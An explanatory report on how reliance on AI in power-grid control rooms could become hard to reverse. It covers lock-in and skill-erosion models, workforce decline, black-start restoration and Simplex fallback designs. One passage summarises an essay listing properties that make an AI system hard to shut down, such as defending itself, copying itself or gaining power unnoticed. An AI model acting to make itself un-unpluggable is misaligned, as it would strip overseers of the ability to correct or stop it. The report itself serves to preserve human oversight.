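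Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, review the less familiar parts of this work. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of correcting a mistaken decision, and found that it tends to be high for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. The control cost of a hosted AI model comes from what a utility gives up after subscribing, such as trained staff. Judged by Collingridge's four features, the subscription looks safe, because it has none of them from the customer's side and can be started or cancelled within weeks.

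The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into one that is not necessarily the best. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out a simple model in which people arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Suppose some of them initially value B 10 points above A, and each earlier adopter adds one point to a technology's value. Once A leads by more than 10 adopters, even the people who initially preferred B choose A. If a government decides that B was better when A leads by 50, it must subsidize B by more than 40 points to get those people to choose it, and the required subsidy rises with each new adopter of A.

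Control-room AI could follow this pattern if training courses, suppliers and technical standards all come to assume its use. However, adopters in Arthur's model never give up a technology. The model therefore explains why the next utility would choose AI and why conventional products might disappear from the market, but not what it would cost an existing user to stop using AI.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, offer a way to put a price on avoiding such a trap. Their subject was development that causes environmental damage. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument for a tract of land that somebody can develop now or later, but cannot restore. Waiting has a value if the owner will learn something before having to decide:

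option value = E[max(keep, develop)] − max(E[keep], E[develop])

E stands for the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes. The result is never negative, because choosing after learning the facts is at least as good as choosing before.

Suppose a utility can scrap its manual control panels today, or keep them for a year and then decide. Keeping them for a second year would cost $2 million. There is a 5 per cent chance that the utility will have to withdraw its AI in that second year. If it does, the panels would save $30 million, or $28 million after upkeep. If the utility decides today, scrapping looks better, because keeping the panels has an expected value of 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × 28 = −$0.5 million. But if it will know by the end of the first year whether it must withdraw the AI, it can wait and pay for the second year only if it will need the panels. That option is worth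 0.05 × 28 = $1.4 million, so the utility should pay up to that amount to keep the panels this year.

This calculation assumes that the warning comes in time and that somebody can still work the panels. A fallback that nobody uses decays, unlike undeveloped land, which keeps its value while its owner waits. It is closer to the advertising and dealer networks in *Perishable Investment and Hysteresis in Capital Formation*, which quickly become worthless if a firm leaves them unused. A utility therefore has to pay for drills as well as storage to keep the option of using its fallback.

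### Hysteresis: the way back differs from the way in

A shallow lake can turn cloudy when nutrients rise past a certain level, and then clear only when they fall far below it. This difference between the path in and the path back is called hysteresis. *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1991) describes it as the permanent effects of temporary shifts, and finds that it matters even when a decision is only slightly irreversible.

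*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) applies the idea to AI. Simulated workers do a task either unaided or with AI, and tend to copy peers who earn more. Workers who do the task unaided earn an amount equal to their skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, while those who use AI earn a fixed amount, b, regardless of skill. Skill grows with unaided practice and fades with AI use.

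A population of experts takes up AI only if b is greater than 1. Once everybody relies on AI, however, b has to fall below about 0.32 before they return to unaided work. Anybody who stops using AI has almost no skill at first, earns little, and tends to go back to it before relearning enough for others to follow. Between 0.32 and 1, the population can stay in either state, depending on its history. In one set of runs, Lambiotte temporarily raised b from 0.6 to 1.2. Every population returned to unaided work when the increase lasted 15 time units, but none did when it lasted 17. If workers reconsider their use of AI about once a week, four months of low prices would be enough to keep them reliant on it after prices rose again.

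The threshold of return depends on how fast people relearn a skill, but not on how fast they lose it. Doubling the speed of relearning raised the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, so people went back to working without AI at a higher value of AI. Who holds the skill also matters. In one comparison, skill held by people working without AI contributed about three times as much to a return as the same amount held by AI users. A utility that counts its qualified staff without checking who still practises could therefore badly misjudge its ability to go back.

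Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data. Its workers also choose for themselves whether to use AI, whereas a utility can order its staff to stop. The thresholds are therefore a better guide to whether people who chose to give up AI would keep working without it than to whether a service would survive an ordered withdrawal.

### The enrichment paradox

The most ambitious of these models is in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026). The name comes from ecology, where enriching the food supply of a prey species can destabilise both the prey and its predators. In the model, AI is the enriched resource, and improving it can cause human capability to collapse.

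The model has two variables, each running from 0 to 1. H is human capability, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. They change over time as follows:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

The first part of the capability equation is learning. People learn at rate α, only on tasks they still do themselves (1 − D), and faster when they already know something (H). The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets them restart from nothing. The second part is forgetting, which has rate β and increases with delegation. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own, with sensitivity γ. They also copy each other, with strength δ.

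If K is below 1, there are two stable outcomes: full capability with no delegation, or no capability with full delegation. If K is above 1, only the second is stable.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different values of K. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95. The fall was steepest at about K = 0.85, which they call the critical AI capability, K*. When they changed the other settings, K* ranged from roughly 0.82 to 0.92.

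The threshold K* of 0.85 depends on the population's starting point and on random variation, as well as on the AI. In the equations alone, a population that starts with a capability of 0.95 and delegates 2 per cent of its tasks stays near full capability for every K below 1. The simulated people started at 0.8, already delegated 10 per cent, and were subject to random variation that could push them over the boundary between the two outcomes. Park and colleagues estimate K for real systems from exam-style tests in general knowledge, coding, medicine and law, on which GPT-4 scored 0.86 in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in 2025. Those scores are weak evidence of whether a grid operator is near a threshold.

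The prediction about recovery matters most for withdrawal. Park and colleagues argue that once capability is close to zero, removing the AI will not restore it on any practical timescale, and they write of centuries. Their equation predicts a faster recovery. With the AI gone, D is 0, the forgetting term disappears and capability always grows. Growth starts at only αε, or 0.0005 per step with α = 0.05, and the paper's supplement gives about 2,000 steps as the time to reach half of full capability. But learning speeds up as skill returns, and solving the equation gives about 92 steps. Elsewhere, the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8. If a step is a month, 92 steps is under eight years, and if it is a year, most of a century. Either could be too long for a utility, but capability would slowly recover as long as nobody started using the AI again.

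Recovery is faster when training programmes, documents and apprenticeships survive. Raising ε, which represents their survival, from 0.01 to 0.25 cut the recovery time from 77.8 to 28 units. Regular practice also helps. With K at 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI left capability at 0.305, compared with 0.159 in the baseline. That is the headline gain of 92 per cent, but it is still less than a third of full capability. People had to do two-fifths of their tasks without AI to keep more than half.

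Park and colleagues set β using studies of people who had lost an automated aid. They also fitted the capability equation to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit was close, but many other things affect school scores, and a gradual decline cannot show whether capability can collapse suddenly. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports the model's decay rates but not its thresholds, and they describe K* as a hypothesis.

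Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, derives a stricter kind of irreversibility by assuming that rebuilding needs mentors, routines and institutional memory. Below a minimum level, capacity keeps shrinking even after the AI is removed, and only a deliberate effort to rebuild can reverse the decline. With Battu's illustrative settings, that minimum is about 5 per cent of full capacity, so removing the AI would be enough for recovery unless an organisation had lost nearly all its capacity. Battu disagrees with Park and colleagues about whether people can relearn from almost nothing without teachers. For a control room, this depends largely on whether any instructors are left.

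Battu's model also shows how the loss can stay hidden. Familiar work continues as before, while the chance of escaping a routine that no longer suits the conditions falls as capacity shrinks. That chance is roughly proportional to e^(−c/z), where z is remaining capacity and c is the difficulty of the change. If c is 3, halving capacity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance to about a twentieth of what it was.

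### Five things that can be lost

The threshold at which reliance on AI becomes irreversible depends on what an operator would have to rebuild. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues on a much larger scale, delegation becomes permanent only when there is no realistic means of restoration left. The thresholds and warning signs below are inferences from what each asset needs to stay usable.

| What is lost | What rebuilding takes | First warning sign | Threshold |
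|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Instructors, trainees and years of supervised practice | Newly qualified staff have never worked a shift without AI | The last instructors leave |
| Manual equipment | Design, purchase, installation and testing, mostly during planned shutdowns | A manual control breaks and nobody repairs it | Its space and wiring have gone to other uses, and the service cannot stop long enough to refit it |
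| Documents and data | A survey of the site, then new procedures and trials of each one | Engineers update the AI after a change to the plant, but not the manual | Nobody left can explain the old settings |
| Suppliers of old parts | A new production line, or a redesign around current parts | A supplier announces a date for last orders | The last maker has closed and the spares have run out |
| Designs that people can operate | Conventional automation, or slower running with wider safety margins | The operator approves a limit that is safe only while the AI is on | The service cannot meet demand at a speed people can manage |

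The signs of a shortage of trained people appear years before the shortage itself. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a study of software development, notes that a junior developer whose learning suffered in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until between 2030 and 2035. In the meantime, the organisation relies more on its experienced staff, a shift also described in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026). The work still gets done, so managers have little reason to notice that nobody is being trained to replace those staff.

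A single utility can keep its own staff, equipment and manuals by paying for them, but the factories that supply it need enough customers to stay open. If most utilities stop buying manual switchgear controls, the remaining ones may be unable to get parts at a reasonable price. They can stockpile spares, but this only delays the shortage.

If a system's design no longer allows people to operate it, training cannot restore that ability. The operator has to install conventional automation or change the physical system, for example by holding more generation in reserve. Rebuilding times can also add up, because trainees need equipment to practise on and procedures to follow. A utility that needs two years to refit its panels and three to train its staff may need five years in total.

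### An illustration with 100 operators

The following figures are invented for illustration. A utility has 100 operators who can run its grid by hand, and needs 60 to do so. Each year, 8 per cent of those remaining leave. Their replacements learn only to work with AI, so they do not count. After t years, the number of qualified operators is:

N = 100e^(−0.08t)

This falls to 60 when t = ln(100/60)/0.08, or about 6.4 years. (If the 8 per cent leave all at once at the end of each year, the same calculation gives 6.1.)

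If training a new operator takes three years, the utility has to start by year 3.4, when it still has 76 qualified operators, 16 more than it needs. From year 6.4, it would need about five newly qualified operators a year to stay at 60. If it waits until it has only 60 operators to start training, it will have 47 when the first class finishes.

The example optimistically assumes that operators who stay keep their skill. If another 5 per cent a year become unable to run the grid by hand for lack of practice, the number who still can falls to 60 after 3.9 years, and the utility has to start training within 11 months.

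Losing instructors can also bring the date forward. Suppose the last instructor in manual operation retires at the end of year 5, and trainees need an instructor throughout. The last class then has to start by year 2 instead of year 3.4, and must include future instructors. At the end of year 5, the utility still has 67 qualified operators and seems to have a margin, but it can no longer train more in the usual way. If it starts then and needs two years to create new instructors, its first new operators will qualify in year 10, when 45 of the original 100 remain. The utility might borrow instructors from a neighbour, unless the neighbour stopped training people at the same time.

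*The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a similar workforce, in which senior staff retire and juniors replace them. In the model, nobody can trust the AI's output on some tasks, and juniors become competent at those tasks only by doing them themselves. If they delegate everything, the supply of new seniors falls to zero. The model's remedy is for juniors to do a share of that work unaided, with lower quality for a time. Control rooms could reduce the risk by having juniors do some of this work on a simulator.

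### When an order to disconnect is believable

An order to disconnect an AI system is believable only if carrying it out would cost less than leaving the AI running. Suppose withdrawal would cost a utility $200 million in emergency staffing and lost service, and a suspected fault in the AI would cause $1 billion of damage if it is real. Disconnecting is cheaper only if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 20 per cent. If the fallback decays and the cost of withdrawal rises to $800 million, that threshold rises to 80 per cent. Above $1 billion, disconnecting would not be justified on cost alone even if the fault were certain.

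The dependence therefore affects decisions long before anyone gives the order to disconnect the AI. A supplier that knows its customer cannot realistically disconnect has less reason to fix faults quickly or keep prices down. Staff who do not expect the order are less likely to take drills seriously.

Battu shows that users of AI will adopt too much of it if they value future human capacity less than society does. Similarly, a utility's managers may save money by letting its fallback capacity decay, while customers would suffer most of the harm from a long blackout.

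*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay prompted by a question from British foreign-policy officials, lists dependence as one of six properties that make a system hard to shut down, or "un-unpluggable". A system may gain power too fast for people to react, gain it without their noticing, have no single point of failure, be able to defend itself, or spread by copying itself. Other valuable things may also depend on it, so that removing it would damage them too. Dependence can make a system hard to shut down even if the AI is neither hostile nor very capable. It also gives everybody who would lose from a shutdown a reason to oppose it, which raises the question of who the "we" in the title is. According to the essay, this collateral damage will probably be the most immediate obstacle, along with people's emotional attachment to AI systems.

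Whether a shutdown order is believable depends on more than the losses it would cause. A law or an automatic shutoff can remove the operator's choice, and a regulator might accept a large loss once to show that it will enforce its rules. But a government can suspend a law when the alternative is a week without power, and engineers can bypass a shutoff, so such commitments are more convincing when the fallback works.

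### The skills that society gave up

One reply is that people have abandoned many skills without harm. Few people can still do long division quickly or manage a team of horses, and hardly anyone wants to pay to preserve those skills. Society also could not give up electricity without unacceptable consequences, yet few people think it should have avoided electricity for that reason.

Park and colleagues answer that calculators are safe because they replace so little. In their model, a calculator covers 1 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI covers 80 per cent, values they chose rather than measured. They also tested the idea that people can put the time they save into another skill. Total capability rose slightly, but only while the AI was good at one skill and poor at the other. Once it was good at both, both human skills collapsed.

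A more practical difference is that many control rooms could lose a shared AI model on the same day. Calculators are separate devices with a narrow job, so nobody is likely to have to switch them all off at once. Irreversible dependence does harm when people lose something before they can relearn how to manage without it.

The reply is right about much of what AI replaces. Battu accepts that some of the human effort AI removes is redundant, and in the control panel example, keeping the option open was worth only $1.4 million a year. A utility could safely let its staff forget how to forecast load by hand, because conventional software can do that. It would take a much bigger risk by letting the last people who can take a line out of service by telephone retire.

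## Black start: how a dead power grid is restarted

If a power grid shuts down completely, its operators have to restart it from generators that need no outside electricity, a procedure called black start. Most operators never use this fallback, but they maintain it through contracts, written plans, drills and tests. This makes it a useful model for maintaining the ability to run infrastructure without AI. Operators in Texas came close to needing a black start in 2021, and operators in Spain and Portugal needed one in 2025.

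### Why a power station needs electricity to start

Most large power stations need electricity to start, according to FERC, the US federal energy regulator. In a steam plant, electric pumps force water into the boiler, fans blow in air, and other motors circulate cooling water and oil the turbine's bearings, all before the generator has produced anything. A large unit can need more than 10 megawatts for this, and normally takes it from the grid. A nuclear plant needs power even after it shuts down, because its fuel keeps giving off heat that pumps must carry away. It has diesel generators for that purpose, but operators try to reconnect it to the grid early.

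A black-start unit needs so little power to start that it can supply that power itself. In a hydroelectric plant, a battery or a small diesel generator can open the water gates and magnetise the main generator, which the falling water then turns. Some gas turbines can also start without grid power, using a diesel engine to spin them up, but they still need gas.

### From one generator to a whole grid

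Operators first use the black-start unit to energise a busbar, the conductor that joins the lines at a substation. They then close breakers one at a time along the cranking path, a planned route to a larger power station, so that the station's pumps and fans can run.

The first difficulty is controlling voltage. A long line that carries almost no load behaves like a capacitor and raises the voltage at its far end, sometimes enough to damage equipment or trip the only generator running. Operators therefore energise as few lines as they can and connect some load or a reactor (a coil that absorbs the excess).

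The running plants and the load connected to them form an island, a small grid with its own frequency. In a continental grid, thousands of heavy spinning machines cushion any mismatch between supply and demand, whereas an island may have only one. When operators connect a load ΔP, the frequency starts to change at the rate:

df/dt = −f₀ΔP / (2HS)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency (50 hertz in Europe) and S is the combined rating of the running generators. H is how many seconds the energy stored in their rotation could supply that much power.

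If operators connect 5 megawatts of load to a single 100-megawatt hydro unit with an H of 3 seconds, the frequency at first falls by about 0.4 hertz per second, and the unit's governor can usually open the gates in time to stop the fall. If they connect 30 megawatts, the frequency falls by 2.5 hertz per second. After one second it would reach 47.5 hertz, the level below which Spanish generators no longer have to stay connected, and the island would probably collapse. Once the island has 600 megawatts of generators running, a 30-megawatt step lowers the frequency no faster than the 5-megawatt step did with one unit.

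Portugal's operators followed this pattern in 2025. *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*, from the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, reports that they reconnected customers in steps of about 5 megawatts, then 10, then 30. Luís Seca, an engineer on the institute's board, says that reconnecting too fast can cause further collapses and that some did occur.

The size of each step is hard to judge because customers who have been without power draw more than usual when it returns. Suppose a district has 2,500 electric heaters of 8 kilowatts each, and each normally runs a quarter of the time, so together they usually draw 5 megawatts. After a winter night without power, every house is cold and every heater switches on at once, so the district draws 20 megawatts until the houses warm up. In the 100-megawatt island, the frequency would fall four times as fast as the operators had planned.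 Operators deal with this surge, called cold-load pickup, by reconnecting smaller areas and waiting between them.

Eventually, the islands are large enough to join. Operators make the voltages and frequencies of two islands nearly equal, wait until their alternating currents are in step, and close the breaker between them. If they close it at the wrong moment, power surges from one island to the other and can trip or damage generators in both. Once the islands are joined, the larger island can take bigger blocks of load, and restoration speeds up.

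### Contracts, plans, training and tests

Since operators can go a whole career without a blackout, regulators require them to prepare for one. The main North American rules are two NERC standards, *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (EOP-005-3) and *System Restoration Coordination* (EOP-006-3). Under the first, each transmission operator must have a restoration plan approved by its reliability coordinator, which oversees the wider region. The plan must name every black-start unit and its capacity, set out the cranking paths and first switching steps, state acceptable voltage and frequency limits, and explain how nuclear plants will get power. Operators must keep copies in their main and backup control rooms.

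The transmission operator and the owner of each black-start unit need a written agreement or an agreed procedure, and the owner has 24 hours to report any change in what the unit can do. The standards also set intervals for practice and checking:

| What the standards require | How often |
|---|---|
| Transmission operator reviews its plan | Every year |
| Control-room operators train in restoration | Every year |
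| Reliability coordinator runs restoration drills | Twice a year |
| Reliability coordinator asks each operator in the plans to join a drill | At least every two years |
| Staff who start the black-start units train for at least two hours | Every two years |
| Field crews with unusual restoration tasks train for at least two hours | Every two years |
| Plant owner tests each black-start unit | At least every three years |
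| Transmission operator verifies that the whole plan would work | At least every five years |

In the three-yearly test, the unit must start with no support from the grid and energise a busbar. If it cannot safely energise one during the test, the owner may show in another way that it is able to. The transmission operator may use simulations instead of a physical test for the five-yearly check. A utility can therefore meet every requirement without ever having used its black-start unit to start the next power station, the step on which the rest of the plan depends. Two hours of training every two years is also little preparation for a crew that would be doing the job for the first time during a blackout.

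European countries obtain black start services in different ways. Portugal pays particular plants under contract. Spain makes the service compulsory for certain plants, according to the Spanish government's report on the 2025 blackout, *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*. Britain's grid operator, NESO, has contracts with generators and now also has a legal deadline for restoring power.

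NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* sets out that obligation. By 31 December 2026, NESO must be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in each of seven regions within 24 hours, and all of Great Britain's demand within five days. Because the 24-hour target applies to each region, NESO can't meet it by restoring London quickly and leaving Scotland until later.

As of early December 2026, that date stands. NESO's *Assurance Framework 2026–27* says the company will meet it with the industry's cooperation. A related change to the Grid Code, the technical rulebook for companies that use the grid, will be late. NESO's consultation on the change, known as GC0186, schedules the final report to the energy regulator, Ofgem, for late spring 2027, and describes finishing by the deadline as ideal but "not critical". Only modelling and partial tests will be available to judge whether Britain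 could restore 60 per cent of demand in a day, because a full test would require shutting down the national grid.

The British standard is in effect an impact tolerance for a total blackout, and operators can plan around its regional part. No comparable standard sets how much of a service an operator must deliver, and how soon, after withdrawing an AI system.

### Texas in February 2021

In February 2021, extreme cold froze equipment and cut fuel supplies across Texas and the south-central United States. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) counted 4,124 outages, cuts in output and failed starts at 1,045 generating units in the affected area. The Texas grid came close to collapse early on 15 February. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), its frequency, normally 60 hertz, stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes.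 After nine minutes at that level, automatic protection would have begun disconnecting more power stations. ERCOT, the grid's operator, prevented a collapse by ordering utilities to cut off customers.

Had the grid collapsed, ERCOT would have turned to its 28 black-start units. All of them used natural gas as their main fuel, and 82 per cent had an outage, a cut in output or a similar failure during the storm, according to *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*, a news report on a later federal study. The cold that could have collapsed the grid was also disabling the units needed to restart it. More than the five unaffected units may still have been able to start at any given moment, because the failures happened over several days and a unit running at reduced output may still be able to energise a line.

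The falling gas supply made the position worse. According to FERC, total US gas production fell by 28 per cent between 4 and 17 February. Much of the equipment that produces and moves gas runs on electricity, so a total blackout would have reduced the supply further. The units could start without electricity from the grid, but they relied partly on the grid for the delivery of their fuel.

During a storm in December 2022, 155 units capable of black start in the eastern United States and Canada also became unavailable at some point within four days, according to Texas RE's *Blackstart Capability Study*. A unit that passes its test on a mild day, with plenty of gas in the pipeline, may still fail in the weather most likely to bring down the grid.

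### Spain and Portugal in April 2025

On 28 April 2025, rising voltages made generators in Spain disconnect one after another, and the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years in *28 April 2025 Blackout*. A panel of 49 experts published its final report on the blackout in March 2026.

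Spain's restoration plan divided the country into seven zones, most of which were to start from their own hydroelectric plants. Operators would also bring in power from France and Morocco, whose grids were still running. The timeline below, in Spanish time, combines the government's report with details from ENTSO-E (2025) and the trade publication PAC World.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:35 and 12:43 | Portugal's operator asks its two black-start plants to start |
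| 12:44 | France energises a Spanish substation near the western end of the border |
| 13:04 | Morocco energises a line into southern Spain |
| 13:07 | The first Spanish customers, with a demand of 31 megawatts, get power back |
| 13:35 | France energises a second route, in the east |
| 14:34 | The Moroccan supply trips, and operators have to restart the southern island |
| 14:46 | All Spain's nuclear plants confirm that they have outside power |
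| 15:14 | The first Spanish thermal unit connects |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants start, after failed attempts |
| 17:49 to 19:53 | Operators join Spain's main islands |
| 18:36 | Spain energises a line into Portugal |
| About 22:30 | Roughly half of Spanish demand has power |
| 00:22 | Portugal finishes restoring its transmission grid |
| About 04:00 | Spain finishes restoring its transmission grid |
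| 07:00 | 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand has power |

Spain recovered nearly all its demand in under 19 hours, which was good by the British yardstick, but the self-starting plants contributed less than the plan intended. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's 472-page report, lists failed attempts to start from local plants in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia. These places lie in five of the plan's seven zones, and operators had to energise them from neighbouring areas. Other attempts succeeded, and eight black-start islands were running in Spain by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. However, the three islands at the centre of the restoration, in Catalonia, the Basque Country and the south, all had support from France or Morocco.

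Portugal could not draw power from a neighbour at first, because its only land border is with Spain, which had also lost power. Its first black-start plant succeeded more than three and a half hours after the grid operator's first request. The prime minister, Luís Montenegro, said the next day that two such plants were not enough, and ECO News' *Government targets two power plants for black start function* reports plans to add two more. Portugal could probably have recovered alone, but much more slowly, because it had already restored power to two separate sections of its grid before electricity arrived from Spain.

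The panel identified several causes of delay besides the failed starts. Voice communications broke down at local distribution companies and power plants, although the national operators' systems kept working. Operators also struggled to keep islands stable because they could not see or control much of the solar generation connected to local networks. When they energised a line with many solar panels on it, the panels could start feeding in power the island did not need. Such problems add up in a restoration this large, which involved more than 7,000 remote switching operations according to Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator.

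The panel recommended mandatory, realistic tests every three years of starting a plant without the grid and running it in an island. It also wanted joint training for grid companies and power plants, and at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not rely on public networks. Digital Substation, a trade publication, adds that plants should repeat the tests after any significant change to their voltage control or protection. Retesting after significant changes would also suit an AI fallback, because a utility may change its software many times in three years.

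### From restarting a grid to withdrawing an AI system

Most parts of a black start have a counterpart in the withdrawal of AI from a control room.

| Black start | Withdrawal of AI | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Self-starting unit | AI-independent fallback | Does anything it needs rely on AI? |
| Cranking path | Order in which staff take over each function | Which function must work before the next can start? |
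| Small island | One desk or district that runs without AI | Can staff keep it stable before they add another? |
| Cold-load pickup | Backlog of work after the switch-off | How much faster than normal can staff work? |
| Synchronising | Joining areas run with AI and areas run without it | Do both have the same record of the grid's state? |
| Support from a live neighbour | Staff or tools from another utility | Would the same withdrawal affect that utility too? |

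A utility whose operators can read the displays and schedule plants by hand may still depend on AI. Those operators may rely on a demand forecast that a neighbouring company produces with AI, or on a telephone exchange that uses it to route emergency calls. To check that its fallback is independent, the utility has to trace what it relies on at least one step beyond its own control room, as Texas needed to do with the gas for its units.

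A cranking path starts with the equipment that other equipment needs, and the handover from AI to staff should follow the same order. If the fallback for scheduling power plants needs a load forecast, staff should have the conventional forecast working before they take over scheduling. An emergency shutdown is closer to a black start than a planned withdrawal is, because staff have to rebuild the functions in order, starting with the first.

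AI features that a utility doesn't know it has could pose a problem similar to that of Spain's solar panels. Suppose staff switch off a central AI system and start controlling voltage by hand, while a vendor's software in some substations keeps adjusting the same equipment. The staff and the software would each be correcting for the other's actions. Operators would need to find and disable such features before taking over, just as restorers now want rules for when solar panels may reconnect.

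Cold-load pickup and a backlog of work both make the first hours harder than normal operation. Cold-load pickup fades as houses warm up, but a backlog shrinks only if the fallback has capacity to spare or managers cancel some of the work. For example, reviewing equipment outages for California's grid operator takes about 40 hours of analysts' time a day. If the operator withdrew its AI and needed two days to get the manual process running, it would start with a backlog of 80 hours. A team that could do 50 hours of reviews a day would clear the backlog in eight days. A team that could do only 40 would never clear it, and with 35 it would keep growing.

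One limit of the comparison is that the two processes start from different conditions. After a blackout, operators begin with no customers connected and choose how fast to add them, whereas when they withdraw AI from a working grid, every customer is already connected. They could make the job smaller by disconnecting some customers, but few regulators would accept that for a planned change.

Black start also restores the system that people were running the day before. Spain's operators brought back the same lines, power stations and control screens and kept using them, though with stricter security margins. Withdrawing AI moves a service to a different way of working, which the newest staff may never have seen and which may have to last for years. A black-start plan ends once the normal grid is running again, so even a perfect record of black starts would not show whether people could keep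 a fallback going through holidays, resignations and a second winter.

Help from outside is less certain too. France could energise Spanish lines because the blackout had barely affected its own grid. Neighbouring utilities that share an AI supplier could lose it on the same day. Their restart would then be more like Portugal's, which was delayed for hours that afternoon until the Spanish line came back, than Spain's quick start.

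Even so, black start is evidence that an industry can maintain a rarely used ability for decades if somebody pays for it and inspects it. The failed starts suggest how much less to trust such an ability when it exists mainly on paper. A utility that claims to have a fallback for its AI, but has no named staff, no test within three years and no drill with its neighbours, has less reason for confidence than Spain or Texas had.

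### Do restoration tools now use AI?

If restarting the grid came to require AI, the dependence would be circular, because AI needs electricity to run. Researchers are working on restoration tools that use AI. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) proposes language-model agents that help decide which customers to reconnect, with conventional calculations to check that each plan is physically possible. *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026) describes a way to bring grid sensors back after a disaster, in which a language model coordinates the work and explains the choices to a human operator, while established software does the calculations.

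Both are research proposals, and neither shows that any grid operator needs AI to restart its grid. Their design also limits dependence on the language model, because operators could still do the calculations without it, though they would have to run the software and interpret its results themselves. Other new restoration tools may not use AI. NESO's *Assurance Framework 2025–26* (2024) includes a timetable for one called RDST, and software of this kind can run on conventional optimisation.

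Ricardo Bessa, who coordinates power-system research at INESC TEC, argues that major blackouts are too rare to provide enough data to train AI, and that they unfold faster than modern AI or people can react. Speed matters less in restoration, which takes hours, but the lack of data is still a problem because a model that learned demand from normal days could badly underestimate cold-load pickup.

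A circular dependence could also develop unplanned. Operators might start using an AI assistant in drills because it quickly finds the right page of the plan or suggests the next breaker to close. EOP-005-3 requires a copy of the plan in the control room but does not require operators to practise without their usual software. A utility could therefore pass its drills every year while its staff became less able to restart the grid without the assistant. Running some drills with the assistant switched off, and with only the equipment that has backup power, would reveal the problem before a blackout.

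## Engineering designs that reduce automation in stages

A black-start plan adds equipment to a dead grid one piece at a time. To withdraw AI from a working grid, operators have to do the reverse, removing automation piece by piece without stopping the service. Engineers in aviation, chemicals and power have designed for similar problems for decades, and their designs have weaknesses that a plan for AI would share.

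### The Simplex architecture

In a Simplex system, a complex controller runs a machine as long as a simpler, verified controller could still take over safely. The computer scientist Lui Sha argued for this design in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw's 2008 doctoral thesis, from Sha's university, describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

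Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. Engineers have proved that the slow one is correct but cannot prove it for the fast one. The system runs the fast program against a timer and checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the result is always sorted, however bad the fast program is.

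Machines are harder to monitor, because often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still stabilise the machine after it obeyed the command. The states from which the controller could do this form the recoverable region. If a command might take the machine outside this region, the monitor rejects it and hands control to the simple controller, which keeps the machine stable but usually runs it less efficiently.

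Suppose an AI system runs the pumps that fill a water tank. The simple controller has to take over when the water reaches this level:

takeover level = L − r(c + h)

L is the level at which the tank overflows, r is the fastest rate at which the water can rise, c is the time between checks, and h is the time the fallback needs to stop the flow. In a tank that overflows at 10 metres, where the water rises by up to 0.1 metres a minute and the monitor checks every minute, the takeover level is 9.7 metres if the simple controller needs two minutes to close the inlet. If the fallback is a person who needs 40 minutes to reach and close the valve, the takeover level drops to 5.9 metres, and the AI can never use the top two-fifths of the tank. A long handover time therefore reduces the capacity the AI can use every day, even if nobody ever withdraws the AI.

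Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software was new. Its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the conditions the older laws can handle.

Newer versions have intermediate steps. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the monitor can block single actions when a problem is local, and transfers control only when the problem is more severe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also describes how the complex controller resumes once the system is safe and stable.

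The design fails if engineers get the recoverable region wrong. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) warns that even formally verified controllers can behave unsafely when the model behind them contains errors. If a storm makes the water rise by 0.2 metres a minute, a takeover at 9.7 metres comes too late, although both controllers work as designed. Engineers also have to write a new switching rule for each use, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes. That is feasible for a tank, but nobody has an equally simple description of the states from which staff could recover when an AI system advises on switching across a whole grid.

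### Airbus flight-control laws

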